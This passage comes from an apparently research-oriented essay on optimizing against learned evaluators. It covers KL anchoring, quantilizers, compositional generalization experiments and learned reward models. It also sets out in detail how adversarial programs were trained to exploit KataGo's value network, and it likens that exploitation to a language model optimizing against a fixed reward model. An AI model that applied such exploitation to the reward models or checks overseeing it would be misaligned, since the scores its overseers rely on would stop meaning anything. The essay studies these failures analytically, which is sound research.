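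A limit on the KL divergence is weaker than a limit on this ratio, because the divergence is an average. Suppose a model copies the reference except that, once in a thousand answers, it produces one that has a probability of $10^{-10}$ under the reference. Its divergence is only about 0.015 nats. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would produce that answer at most once in a hundred million tries.

### The argument about generated faces

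The same difference between sampling and maximizing was central to an informal debate about learned human values. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) responded to Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. For instance, if someone listed everything people care about but left out boredom, the best future according to that list might be one perfect moment repeated forever.

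Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks human, but systems trained on pictures of faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the faces on a website of generated portraits looked misshapen to her, though she had once seen a face made of neon green goo. She showed eight faces from the site that she had not selected for quality. Leaving out a component is a mistake people make when writing a list from memory. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller mistakes, and Yudkowsky's argument has little bearing on those.

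Critics objected that a maximizer would search for the image that a network scores as most face-like, rather than a typical face, and they expected that image not to look human. One of them compared this to writing a really good essay, which requires a reliable way to tell what a good essay is and not just the ability to produce typical ones.

Defenders of the example thought that this confused face generators with face detectors. A face generator turns random numbers into pictures, and setting all those numbers to zero, the most probable input, produces an ordinary face. Nobody makes portraits by maximizing a detector's score, and one commenter expected that a picture chosen to activate a person's own face detection as strongly as possible would look pretty strange too. Another doubted that an agent would choose its plans by maximizing the activation of its own concepts, since people don't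 seem to look for friends that way.

Both sides can be right, because they describe different procedures. The portraits were sampled from a learned reference distribution, not optimized against a score. Nearly every generated face is a novel combination of features, so the portraits are good evidence that a network can learn how thousands of features fit together and produce new combinations that look right. But they don't show that a scorer stays accurate when an optimizer searches for its highest score. The critics' claim about the maximally face-like image was mostly a prediction, although both sides agreed that earlier attempts to maximize a network's response had produced nightmarish pictures.

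The debate then turned to systems in which a generator proposes realistic images and a scorer steers it toward the wanted ones. One defender thought planning could work this way, using a model of realistic futures and a learned judgement of which are good. A critic answered that this is anchoring, much like a KL penalty, and that it works by giving up quality for typicality. Faces are typical of the images such a generator learned from, and the critic predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when a face classifier steered it. He also thought that most good futures would look strange to us today, so a planner held close to past plans could not reach them. The defender answered that a planner can retrain on its own results and so learn to do new things, as people do. That may be true, but retraining on those results moves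 the reference away from human data, so the original guarantee no longer applies.

Faces are also easier to judge than plans. People spot a bad portrait at once, and it does almost no harm, so developers can find and correct mistakes. A person may not see a mistake in a plan before acting on it, and the average error rate doesn't limit how much damage one mistake can do.

### Ordinary parts in an extraordinary whole

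If anchoring whole outputs to human data rules out too much, a developer might anchor their parts instead. Each step of a plan would have to be one that people commonly take, but the optimizer could combine the steps freely. This rule would put into practice the hope of getting superhuman ability from familiar parts.

Suppose again that people fill in a form with ten fields, choosing independently among ten equally likely options for each field. An optimizer always submits the highest-scoring form. A reviewer checking it field by field finds nothing unusual, because each entry appears in a tenth of all human forms. But people would produce this exact form with probability $0.1^{10} = 10^{-10}$, so always submitting it means a KL divergence from the human distribution of $\ln 10^{10}$, or about 23 nats. Choosing the best of 10,000 human samples gives a divergence of at most 8.21 nats, so that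 method can't produce this form every time.

A reviewer who compares many submissions would notice that they are all identical. The optimizer could still pass a check on how often each option appears by rotating through ten forms, the first with option 1 in every field, the second with option 2 in every field, and so on. Each option then appears in a tenth of the submissions, as it does in the human data, so the marginal distributions match exactly. The KL divergence is still 20.7 nats because the joint distribution covers only ten forms instead of ten billion.

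The same thing happens to a quantilizer that works one step at a time. With $q = 0.1$ for each field, no single entry becomes more than ten times as likely, but these factors multiply across the ten fields, so a complete form can become $10^{10}$ times as likely. To limit the factor for the whole form to ten, the designer has to apply $q = 0.1$ once to complete forms or use a $q$ of about 0.79 in each field, though the second option hardly optimizes anything.

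Anchoring the whole still allows combinations that no one has seen, since nearly every new human form is itself a novel combination. The anchor limits how much more often any group of forms can appear than it does under the reference. If an evaluator badly overrates one form in 10,000 under the reference, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose such a form at most 1% of the time. The evaluator's accuracy on ordinary novel combinations therefore carries over to the optimized outputs, except that bad errors can be up to $1/q$ times as frequent.

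This protects patients only if the learned reference is also right about combinations. Suppose doctors prescribe each of the two medicines to 10% of patients but never both to the same patient. A reference model that learned the two rates but treated them as independent would give the pair a probability of 1%. The top-scoring of 100 sampled treatments would then be the poisonous pair 63% of the time, with a KL divergence of at most 3.62 nats from the faulty reference. The divergence from what doctors actually prescribe would be infinite. It is quite possible for the evaluator and the reference to both be wrong about the pair, because they learned from the same records, which include no patients who took both medicines.

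### How much the anchor costs

Protecting the evaluator seems to conflict with letting the optimizer find results that people would almost never produce. Keeping whole outputs very close to human data protects the evaluator but prevents those results. If the optimizer can freely recombine familiar parts, it can reach them, but the guarantee no longer covers them.

If an evaluator makes no serious mistake in a million random tests, we can be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below about three in a million. If an optimizer then makes no output more than 100 times as common as it is in the reference distribution, the evaluator makes serious mistakes on at most about 0.03% of the optimizer's outputs. But an optimizer that reliably produces one particular form with a reference probability of $10^{-10}$ makes that form about ten billion times as common, and no feasible number of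 random tests could support a useful bound at that ratio.

Much improvement is possible long before this point. Beirami and colleagues prove that the best of $n$ answers beats a random reference answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. When ties are negligible, it comes close to that limit, which is about 91% for 10 samples and 99% for 100. They conclude that values of $n$ below 1,000 give very good tradeoffs between this win rate and the KL divergence. However, the evaluator's own scores decide which answer wins, and the win rate doesn't measure how much better the winner is. A fairly tight anchor still allows a user to get the best of a hundred ordinary answers, but probably not a discovery that nobody has come close to making.

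### When recombination is safe

Kuba and colleagues show that the dilemma disappears for some problems. They describe the true value of a design with a functional graphical model, a graph with one node for each variable. Two variables need no line between them if, with all the others fixed, the effect of changing one never depends on the value of the other. For smooth functions, this means the mixed second derivative is zero everywhere. The true value is then a sum of terms, one for each maximal clique. A maximal clique is a group of variables that are all linked to one another, to which no other variable can be added.

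Their theorem bounds the regret, meaning the true value lost by using the method's output in place of the best available design. Up to a constant, the regret is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}} \;\times\; \max_{C}\,\max_{\pi,\,x_C} \frac{\pi(x_C)}{p(x_C)} \;\times\; \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{C}|\sum_C \ln(|\mathcal{F}_C|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The last factor shrinks as the number of examples $N$ grows and also depends on how many functions $\mathcal{F}_C$ the learner considers for each group $C$. The middle factor compares how often the optimizer and the data produce a given setting $x_C$ of one group. A quantilizer limits the same kind of ratio. Without the graph, the theorem would have to use this ratio for complete designs.

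For the ten-field form, the ratio for complete designs can reach $10^{10}$. If the value is a sum over pairs of fields, the ratio for each pair is at most 100, and a million examples cover every pair well. An optimizer can then safely submit a form with a KL divergence of 23 nats, because the value depends only on the pairs and not on whether the whole form is new. A limit on the KL divergence of complete forms would needlessly forbid this. Checking only single fields would be too weak, because it could miss unfamiliar pairs that affect the value.

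Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = -(x_1 - 1)^2 - (x_2 - 2)^2$, whose best point is (1, 2). The data lie in a narrow sloping band that misses this point, although $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 2$ each occur somewhere in it. A method that learns the two terms separately can combine them to find the best point, but one that treats the pair as a single unknown can't, even with unlimited data. Pessimism, which lowers the scores of designs far from the data, doesn't remove the difficulty. With pessimism, the bound depends only on the best design instead of every design the optimizer might choose, but if the data don't cover the best design, the ratio is as large as before.

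Even when the groups are right, the guarantee can weaken or fail because the first factor grows with $\sigma$, the limit on the correlation between the terms of different groups in the data. The factor is 1.4 when $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 10 when it is 0.99, and the guarantee is void when $\sigma$ is 1. Correlation between groups is also the problem in the example of the pink flamingos and grey elephants.

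In one simulation, Kuba and colleagues used variables equal to 0 or 1 and the true value $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + \dots + x_dx_1$, so that only neighbours interacted. When the learner knew the graph, the average regret over 50 runs stayed near zero as they added variables. When they took the best design in the data instead, the regret grew rapidly. In harder tests with 11 to 41 variables, their method had to discover the graph, and it still found better designs than the alternatives, by a margin that grew with the number of variables. Two of the simpler methods soon produced invalid designs. The true function in all these tests was a sum over small groups of variables, so the results show that the method can use such a structure but not how often real problems have one.

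In reinforcement learning, the total reward is by definition a sum over steps, and each term depends on one action and the state in which the agent takes it. For this structure to help, each action has to be familiar *in that state*, and the Push-T recordings lacked many such pairings of action and state. Kuba and colleagues also note that an agent chooses only its actions and can't set the states directly, so they leave reinforcement learning to future work.

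Kuba and colleagues estimate the groups from data. They average the product $x_i x_j y$, where $y$ is the recorded value, and leave out the line between $i$ and $j$ if the average is close to zero. When the inputs are independent and Gaussian, this average is zero for any two variables that don't interact, but it can also be zero for two that do. For example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ interact if the value is $x_1^2 x_2^2$, but the positive and negative products cancel, so the method would wrongly separate them.

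Missing combinations, such as the two medicines taken together, are a worse problem. Kuba and colleagues suggest transforming real data to look Gaussian, for example by removing the correlations, but a transformation can't supply the outcome of a treatment that nobody received. Someone who knows how the medicines work has to draw the line between them in the graph, or someone has to test the pair.

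## Experiments that hold some combinations out of training

Experimenters can remove certain combinations of parts from the training data, make sure every part still appears there in other combinations, and test the trained model on the combinations they removed.

In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), an agent learned to follow instructions and answer questions about objects in a simulated playroom. The experimenters removed from the training data about 23,000 recorded episodes that contained orange ducks, but left in other orange objects and ducks of other colors. On tasks such as lifting an orange duck or naming its color, the agent did only slightly worse than a control agent trained on the same number of episodes without this restriction.

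The control makes this experiment better evidence about combinations than a failure found without one. The large rings that KataGo misjudges differ from ordinary positions in several ways, any of which might cause the error. In the duck experiment, both agents face the same test, and the only planned difference is whether their training included orange ducks. If orange ducks were just hard to see, both agents would do badly. The experimenters also have to define the parts before training, so they can't redefine them afterwards to fit a failure.

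Many experiments leave out the control and compare one model's accuracy on seen and unseen combinations, so a drop in accuracy might only mean that the unseen combinations are harder. Results also depend heavily on which parts the experimenters pick. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, almost no architecture handled new pairings of shape and size across all the datasets that had both attributes, while new pairings of object scale and wall scale were much easier.

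### Colors, digits and shapes

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh varied how many combinations they held out of training. Each experiment uses two labelled concepts, such as color and shape, with $n$ values each, so there are $n^2$ combinations. Training includes $k$ combinations for each value, and the test covers the rest. With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, a network trains on six of the nine combinations, and each color occurs with two of the three shapes. The network has to predict both the color and the shape. Other features, such as position or background, vary freely.

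The conditions favoured the networks. Uselis and colleagues even chose the version from each training run that did best on the test set, so the results probably overstate the networks' performance slightly.

With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, image networks trained from scratch were almost perfect on seen combinations and lost 27 to 95% of their accuracy on unseen ones. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one concept fell by only 3 to 17%. Accuracy on handwritten digits in new colors fell by about 78%, to about 22%. Guessing among three digits would give 33%, so the networks did worse than if they couldn't read the digits at all. They probably learned a shortcut like the one in Lippl and Stachenfeld's context task. If red never occurs with a 7 in training, red is evidence against a 7, and a network that uses this evidence will misread the red 7s in the test.

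Uselis and colleagues added more images of the same combinations, going from 7,500 to 30,000 on two datasets and to as many as 120,000 on two others, but accuracy on unseen combinations still dropped by 60 to 80%. This is less surprising given that these runs used $k = 1$, where each color occurs with exactly one shape. As with the pink flamingos and grey elephants, no number of such images can separate color from shape. The experiment does show that a dataset's size is a poor guide to which combinations it lacks, but the runs with $k = 2$ are the fairer test of the networks.

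Training on more varied combinations did improve accuracy on unseen ones. Accuracy rose when Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values, withholding only one combination per value and keeping the dataset the same size. It also rose when they kept the number of values fixed and showed the network more of the combinations. Both changes increase the share of combinations that the network sees, $k/n$, and Uselis and colleagues describe three phases as this share grows.

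| Share of combinations seen | Accuracy on unseen combinations | Internal features |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | About the level of guessing | Concepts only partly recoverable |
| 25–75% | 60–80% | Concepts fully recoverable, but not arranged additively |
| Over 75% | Over 90% on most datasets | Nearly additive |

"Recoverable" means a simple classifier trained on every combination, including the withheld ones, can predict the concept from the network's features. In the middle phase, the network's features therefore contain the information needed about an unseen combination, but the network doesn't use it correctly. "Additive" means the features of a red square are close to a vector for red plus a vector for square. In the last phase, such sums explained more than 80% of the variation in the features.

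The theorem that two combinations per value are enough applies only to features that are already additive. With ten colors and ten shapes, two per value is 20 of the 100 possible pairs. The networks trained from scratch became strongly additive only after seeing more than three quarters of all pairs, which would be over 75 in this example. Ordinary data cover a much smaller share. Uselis and colleagues counted adjectives and nouns that occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, and found that most of the possible pairs never appeared.

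Pretraining on large image collections helps only partly. Uselis and colleagues used features from CLIP and DINOv2, two pretrained vision models, to estimate a vector for each concept value from two combinations per value. On every dataset, the best model recognized at least one concept in unseen combinations with more than 90% accuracy. CLIP was better with colors and DINOv2 with shapes, but neither was close to perfect on everything. All the pretrained models beat a network trained from scratch, and all improved when the classifier on top of them was trained on more varied combinations. These tests are less controlled than the others, because the pretraining data may have included the held-out combinations.

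### Does scale help?

Research on language supports the same conclusion, although much of it is old. *-CFQ* (2020) increased the amount of training data for translating questions into database queries. New combinations remained difficult at every amount, but more data kept reducing the errors. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) summarizes experiments by Qiu and colleagues in which fine-tuning larger language models on such tasks gave the same or worse performance on new combinations than fine-tuning smaller ones. Larger models did perform better than smaller ones when learning from examples in the prompt, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them.

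*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) varied the size of a robot's vocabulary, always using one third of the possible commands for learning and the rest for testing. The success rate on commands the robot had not learned was 85.1% with six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but 29% with four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. Because the proportion of commands learned was fixed, the experiment seems to separate diversity from coverage. However, the larger vocabulary may have helped partly by providing more examples, since the robot would have learned 60 commands with it and 16 with the smaller one if every combination of words made a command.

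So scale helps mostly when it adds new combinations, which ordinary data collection does to some extent. It is hard to test whether the largest current models behave differently, because their training data are so broad that an experimenter can rarely be sure a combination was absent.

### Recombination through trial and error

The best recent successes come from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 make 16 as $2 \times 2 \times 3 + 4$. They sorted solutions by pattern, ignoring which numbers were used and differences that don't affect the result, such as the order of terms in a sum. Three numbers allow 18 patterns and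 four allow 96.

In one experiment, researchers removed all training puzzles built from the pattern $A/B + C$ or its four-number extensions, such as $A/B + C + D$. Every operation still occurred in other patterns. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, with a reward of 0.1 for a correctly formatted answer and another 0.9 if the answer was correct. The model learned to solve puzzles with the withheld patterns, first producing the three-number pattern and later the longer ones that contain it.

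Before this training, the model could already write expressions of the withheld form, but it very rarely used them on the right puzzles, even when Park and colleagues gave it 512 times as many attempts. Training therefore taught it when to use a form it already knew. The model may also have practised the withheld patterns during training, because a puzzle can have several solutions. For example, 6, 3 and 2 make 4 as either $6 \times 2 / 3$ or $6/3 + 2$. Even after the puzzles built from a pattern are removed, a model can try that pattern on other puzzles and be rewarded for it. Held-out tests of reinforcement learning generally have this problem, because the learner generates much of its own data.

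Some structures stayed difficult even when they were in the training data. When the 1.5B model's four-number solutions ended in a division, they were right 88% of the time if each side of the division contained two numbers, but only 61% if the first side was a single number and the second a three-number expression, as in $A/(B - C/D)$. Park and colleagues attribute this gap to planning, since the model has to write "A divided by" before it has worked out the rest. The gap was smaller for the 7B model, which scored 91% and 80%.

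Their results also suggest that training on diverse patterns matters. In a sample of 10,000 puzzles from an existing Countdown dataset, 18 of the 114 patterns never appeared. A model trained on that dataset was much less accurate than one trained on puzzles spread evenly over the patterns, and it failed to learn most four-number patterns reliably.

*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) compares the same kind of training with ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate correct outputs word by word. It tests Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on four established benchmarks. SCAN turns commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into sequences of actions, COGS turns sentences into logical descriptions, and GeoQuery and CFQ turn questions into database queries. The table gives the percentage of outputs that were exactly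 correct. Its reinforcement learning results use a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 for anything else.

| Test | Llama, imitation | Llama, reward | Qwen, imitation | Qwen, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, new uses of "turn left" | 69.0 | 71.5 | 78.1 | 79.1 |
| COGS | 81.1 | 83.9 | 82.1 | 83.2 |
| GeoQuery, new templates | 50.4 | 52.5 | 73.7 | 75.3 |
| CFQ, average of three tests | 81.1 | 83.1 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
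| SCAN, longer outputs | 11.9 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 22.7 |
| GeoQuery, longer outputs | 43.2 | 45.9 | 28.2 | 32.1 |

The gains were consistent but small, between one and three points on the tests of new combinations and somewhat larger on the tests of length. Most of the advantage disappeared when the models could make ten attempts. On the hardest CFQ test, accuracy with one attempt was 77.9% after imitation and 81.6% after reward training, but with ten attempts it was 83.3% and 83.4%. So reward training mainly raised the ranking of correct answers that the imitation-trained models could already produce. Fu and Liu also found that when the imitation-trained models were wrong, their outputs contained more fragments that were common in the training data.

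Both of these studies computed the reward by checking against the correct answer, so it was accurate for every new combination. They show that an optimizer can learn to produce combinations it was never shown. This makes the problem harder for a learned evaluator, which has to score whatever the optimizer produces.

### What carries over to evaluators

In most of these experiments, the right answer for the whole follows from the parts by a rule that the training data illustrate many times. For example, a picture of a red square is red and square even if no training image showed one. An evaluator can face a harder problem, because the value of the whole may depend on an interaction that occurs nowhere in its training data. A model could recognize both medicines in an unseen prescription and still fail to predict that they are poisonous together. The failures in these experiments are therefore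 better evidence about evaluators than the successes are. If networks often misread new combinations when the parts don't interact, there is little reason to trust them when the parts do.

Classification failures on held-out combinations don't carry over directly to evaluators, because classification accuracy doesn't measure whether a score is too high or too low. An evaluator that gives every unseen combination a low score may be very inaccurate, but an optimizer won't exploit those errors. Results about choosing actions have a similar limit. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, found that a chess model with 270 million parameters consistently chose legal moves in positions very unlike its training data, and good moves in unusual puzzles. This is encouraging, but a model can choose good moves without accurately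 estimating who is winning.

*Factorization Regret Mediates Compositional Generalization in Latent Space* (Schwarcz, 2026) addresses interactions more directly. In its artificial world, an agent must infer the value of a hidden variable from observations that each depend on several variables. An observer that tracks each variable separately becomes confident of the wrong answer in a significant share of cases. Schwarcz set aside a tenth of the variables for testing. Training episodes contained at most one of these and test episodes contained only these, so no two test variables appeared together in training. The network still learned to handle them together, but only when the world contained enough variables. This result depends on a helpful assumption, built into both the world and the network, that each variable has fixed properties that determine how it interacts with every other variable.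 Similarly, someone who learns that a medicine slows breathing by seeing its effects in combination with other medicines can then predict its effect in a new combination.

### Tests of learned reward functions

A few older experiments apply this design to learned evaluators. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) used demonstrations in a set of simulated houses to train a network to reward a simulated robot for carrying out commands such as "go to the cup" or "move the cup to the bed". One test set combined familiar houses, objects and locations in new ways. A planner computed the best possible behaviour according to the learned reward, so the experiment tested the evaluator under full optimization. The robot succeeded in 66.9% of the training tasks and 51.9% of the new combinations. With a network trained directly on the true rewards, it succeeded in 86.1% and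 74.1%, respectively.

| Reward learned from | Type of task | Training tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Move an object | 63.8% | 56.7% |
| Demonstrations | Go to a target | 69.7% | 47.8% |
| True rewards | Move an object | 87.0% | 82.5% |
| True rewards | Go to a target | 85.0% | 67.0% |

Moving a familiar object to a familiar place is the closest match to the pink elephant, and success there fell by only about seven points and four and a half points. Most of the total loss came from the simpler command to go somewhere, which names only one target, so the novelty was probably in pairing that target with that house. No control network was trained on the withheld tasks, so some of the loss may be the usual difference in success between tasks a network has trained on and tasks it hasn't. We also can't tell from a failed task whether the network overrated a wrong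 outcome or failed to recognize the right one.

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, report a case in which optimizing against a learned reward on new combinations worked well. Their agent learned from descriptions of what it had done, and a reward network learned to judge whether a scene matched a description. The descriptions mentioned growing animals, which need food or water, but never growing plants, which need only water. When asked to grow a plant, the agent at first brought food as often as water. The reward network correctly rewarded only water, and the agent gradually shifted to bringing water.

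Colas and colleagues let the agent invent such goals by recombining words and practise them using only the learned reward. Its success on withheld goals rose from 51% to 76%. The reward network processed each object separately with the same weights, which builds in the assumption that objects can be judged one at a time. A version that processed the whole scene together did poorly even on the training goals. The network's input also showed the result of the agent's actions, since a plant that has grown looks bigger. An evaluator that has to predict an action's consequences doesn't have this information.

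*Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (2020), by several of the same researchers, reports a less encouraging result. Its reward network seemed to generalize worse than the agent it was training, especially to new pairings of an attribute and an object, such as "grasp red tree". The network was tested on a separate set of recorded behaviour, and the paper cautions that this may not reflect how well the network did while the agent was learning from it.

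### The missing experiment

These reward networks judged whether a simple goal had been reached. Published experiments that withhold combinations from a reward model trained on preferences, or from the value network of a game engine, and compare it with a control are hard to find. The nearest recent work changes the training data without withholding a known combination. In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward model for generated images did better when its training included extra pairs that target color, number and spatial relations. An image generator trained against this model scored higher on all three than one trained against a version of the reward model trained without those pairs. This is good evidence that the data matter, but it doesn't show whether the gains came from new combinations or from more practice with the same skills.

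The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. An experimenter writes a rule that gives every answer a true value based on a few traits, including two that are good separately and bad together. The rule decides which of two answers wins each comparison, and the experimenter trains two reward models on the results. The two training sets are the same size, but only the second includes answers with both traits. The experimenter then measures how much each model overrates answers with both traits, and how often such answers win best-of-n sampling as $n$ grows. If they win far more often with the first model, the missing combination is the cause. The traits should be invented, because reward models usually start from a language model already trained on text about most ordinary combinations.

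A second version could use an interaction that is predictable from other pairs, as with medicines that slow breathing, to test whether reward models learn such patterns. For a value network, the experimenter could train two small Go engines and delete from one engine's training data every position that contains both of two chosen shapes. On a small enough board, exhaustive search could give the true values of the deleted positions.

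## Attacks on superhuman Go engines and attempts to repair them

Researchers have tested the value networks of Go engines by training programs to find positions that an engine misjudges, then playing the games out to see who won. Reward models for language models can't be checked this way, because an essay has no final result that settles how good it was.

### The rules that matter

In Go, one player has black stones and the other has white, and they take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same colour connected along the grid lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last one captures the group and removes it from the board.

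A group is alive, or permanently safe from capture, if it surrounds two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent can't fill either eye, because a stone placed there would have no liberties while the group would still have a liberty in the other eye. A surrounded group that can't make two eyes usually dies unless it first captures some of the stones around it. When two groups without eyes have each other trapped, the players race to fill the liberties of each other's group.

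At the end of the game, players count the points they occupy or surround. When a group is captured, its owner loses those points and the opponent gains them, so capturing a very large group usually decides the game.

### How KataGo chooses a move

Besides its value network, KataGo has a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability. Strictly speaking, both are outputs of one neural network. KataGo uses them to search a tree of possible moves and replies, adding one position at a time. The number of positions it examines before each move is its number of visits.

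To decide which position to examine next, KataGo starts from the current board and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position it hasn't seen. On its own turns, it follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N - 1}}{1 + n(c)}.$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value estimate over the positions examined so far after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the policy network's probability for that move. $N$ is the number of positions examined from the current choice onward, $n(c)$ is the number examined after $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves with high value estimates, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but have been examined little. On the opponent's turns, KataGo subtracts the second term from the first and follows the move with the lowest result, since the opponent wants KataGo to lose.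 When the search ends, KataGo tends to play the move it has examined most.

Search can correct the value network when it rates a doomed group as safe. A search that reads as far as the capture reaches a board without that group, which is much easier to judge. But if the policy network considers the decisive reply unlikely, the search may take a long time to try it. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the policy network gives that reply a probability of one in 1,000. While the reply remains untried, its second term, the bonus, is about 0.01 after 100 visits and about 1 after a million. Estimated chances of winning can differ by as much as 1, so only the larger bonus is sure to outweigh the difference. Averaging also delays the correction. If the search examines 1,000 positions after a move, and the value network rates 990 of them 99% won and the ten that show the capture close to 0%, the average is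 still about 98%.

KataGo's search is also an optimizer. It steers toward positions that the value network rates highly, including any that the network overrates, so it may help an opponent who is trying to get KataGo into such a position.

According to Wang and colleagues, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search. They estimate that it is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits.

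### Training an opponent for one engine

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained also combines a network with search. It learned from games against a fixed copy of KataGo rather than against itself. It learned only from its own turns in those games, so training rewarded it for beating KataGo and didn't teach it to imitate KataGo.

Wang and colleagues also changed the adversary's search. An ordinary engine's search assumes that the opponent plays much like the engine, so it rejects a move that has a strong reply. The adversary's search predicts the opponent's replies with KataGo's policy network, so it can keep a bad move if KataGo is unlikely to play the strong reply. They needed to run KataGo's network on any position they chose, but they did not need its weights. A language model in training has similar access to a fixed reward model, which scores whatever the language model writes.

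An adversary with random weights would lose almost every game against a strong engine and have few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo, moved on to stronger versions as it improved, and then raised KataGo's search in stages to 131,072 visits. The adversary could also learn from lost games, because its network was trained to predict other things too, such as which player would own each point.

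The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. It got KataGo, playing without search, to pass while behind on points, and a second pass then ended the game. This exploit has little to do with judging an unfamiliar arrangement of stones. After a rule stopped KataGo from passing early, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack on KataGo with this rule in place. The new adversary gets KataGo to build what they call a cyclic group, a large group that closes into a loop around some of the adversary's stones. The adversary also surrounds the loop from outside, and KataGo fails to save it in time.

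### How well the attack worked

The table shows the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary was almost as successful against the protected version, and it did not use the passing trick in any of those wins.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

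The last two figures are rough. With 36 wins in 50 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Still, KataGo lost more often than it won even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. More search helped KataGo overall, which is consistent with search sometimes finding the capture in time.

The adversary used only 600 visits per move in these games, and giving it more didn't improve its results. Its training took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. A stronger Go player would also beat KataGo, so a high win rate alone doesn't prove that the adversary exploits errors.

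The stronger evidence is that the adversary loses to amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. General skill at Go can't explain these results. The adversary's strategy works only against opponents that make a particular kind of mistake, which most human players don't make.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture. Not all of these estimates were necessarily wrong. KataGo may have been winning for much of the game, since the adversary plays badly and a careful player could still have saved the group. But an estimate above 99% one move before the capture, when the group is beyond saving, is clearly wrong. The adversary's value network, which had learned from such games, gave less confident estimates that changed much more slowly.

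### Other engines and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also played their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman engines. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but a player who loses to amateurs should almost never beat either engine. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, so it kept mispredicting the new opponents' moves.

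A person can adapt more easily than the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a human professional almost certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people have since used the strategy against several engines, including ELF OpenGo and FineArt.

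The human wins show that the attack exploits a mistake KataGo makes across a whole family of positions, rather than depending on one memorized sequence of moves or on tiny details of its network that only a program could find. People can learn to recognize these positions from game records, and the attack also works on engines that the adversary never trained against.

Timbers and colleagues (2022) independently developed a similar attack in *Approximate Exploitability*. They trained a program against a private replica of AlphaZero, the DeepMind system whose training method KataGo extends. Wang and colleagues report that this program won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% against the replica with 800 visits. They estimate that the replica at 800 visits was at least as strong as a top-200 professional. KataGo is therefore not the only Go program with exploitable errors,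 but these win rates don't show whether both attacks relied on the same kind of position.

### Three attempts at repair

Go should be an easy place to fix such a flaw, because the rules limit what an attacker can do, the engines are already far stronger than people, and a person can explain to a novice how to defend against the cyclic attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three repairs by training new adversaries against each repaired engine, since an engine that beats an old adversary may have learned to stop only that one.

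| Engine | Adversary | Engine's visits | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023, with circular positions in training | Original | 32 | 0% |
| Same | Original with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Trained further again | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Last in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
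| Same | Separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Separately trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Original | 512 | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | Original with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The win rates aren't directly comparable across all the rows, because the engines differ in strength and the attacks differ in training. The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues, who had already tested an early form of the first repair.

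#### Adding circular positions

In December 2022 David Wu, KataGo's developer, set 0.08% of its self-play training games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. He later added other configurations that Go players had found online, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 of its games against the May 2023 version even when that version used only 32 visits. But after another 1,155 GPU days of training against the repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits. It still captured cyclic groups, in a slightly different way.

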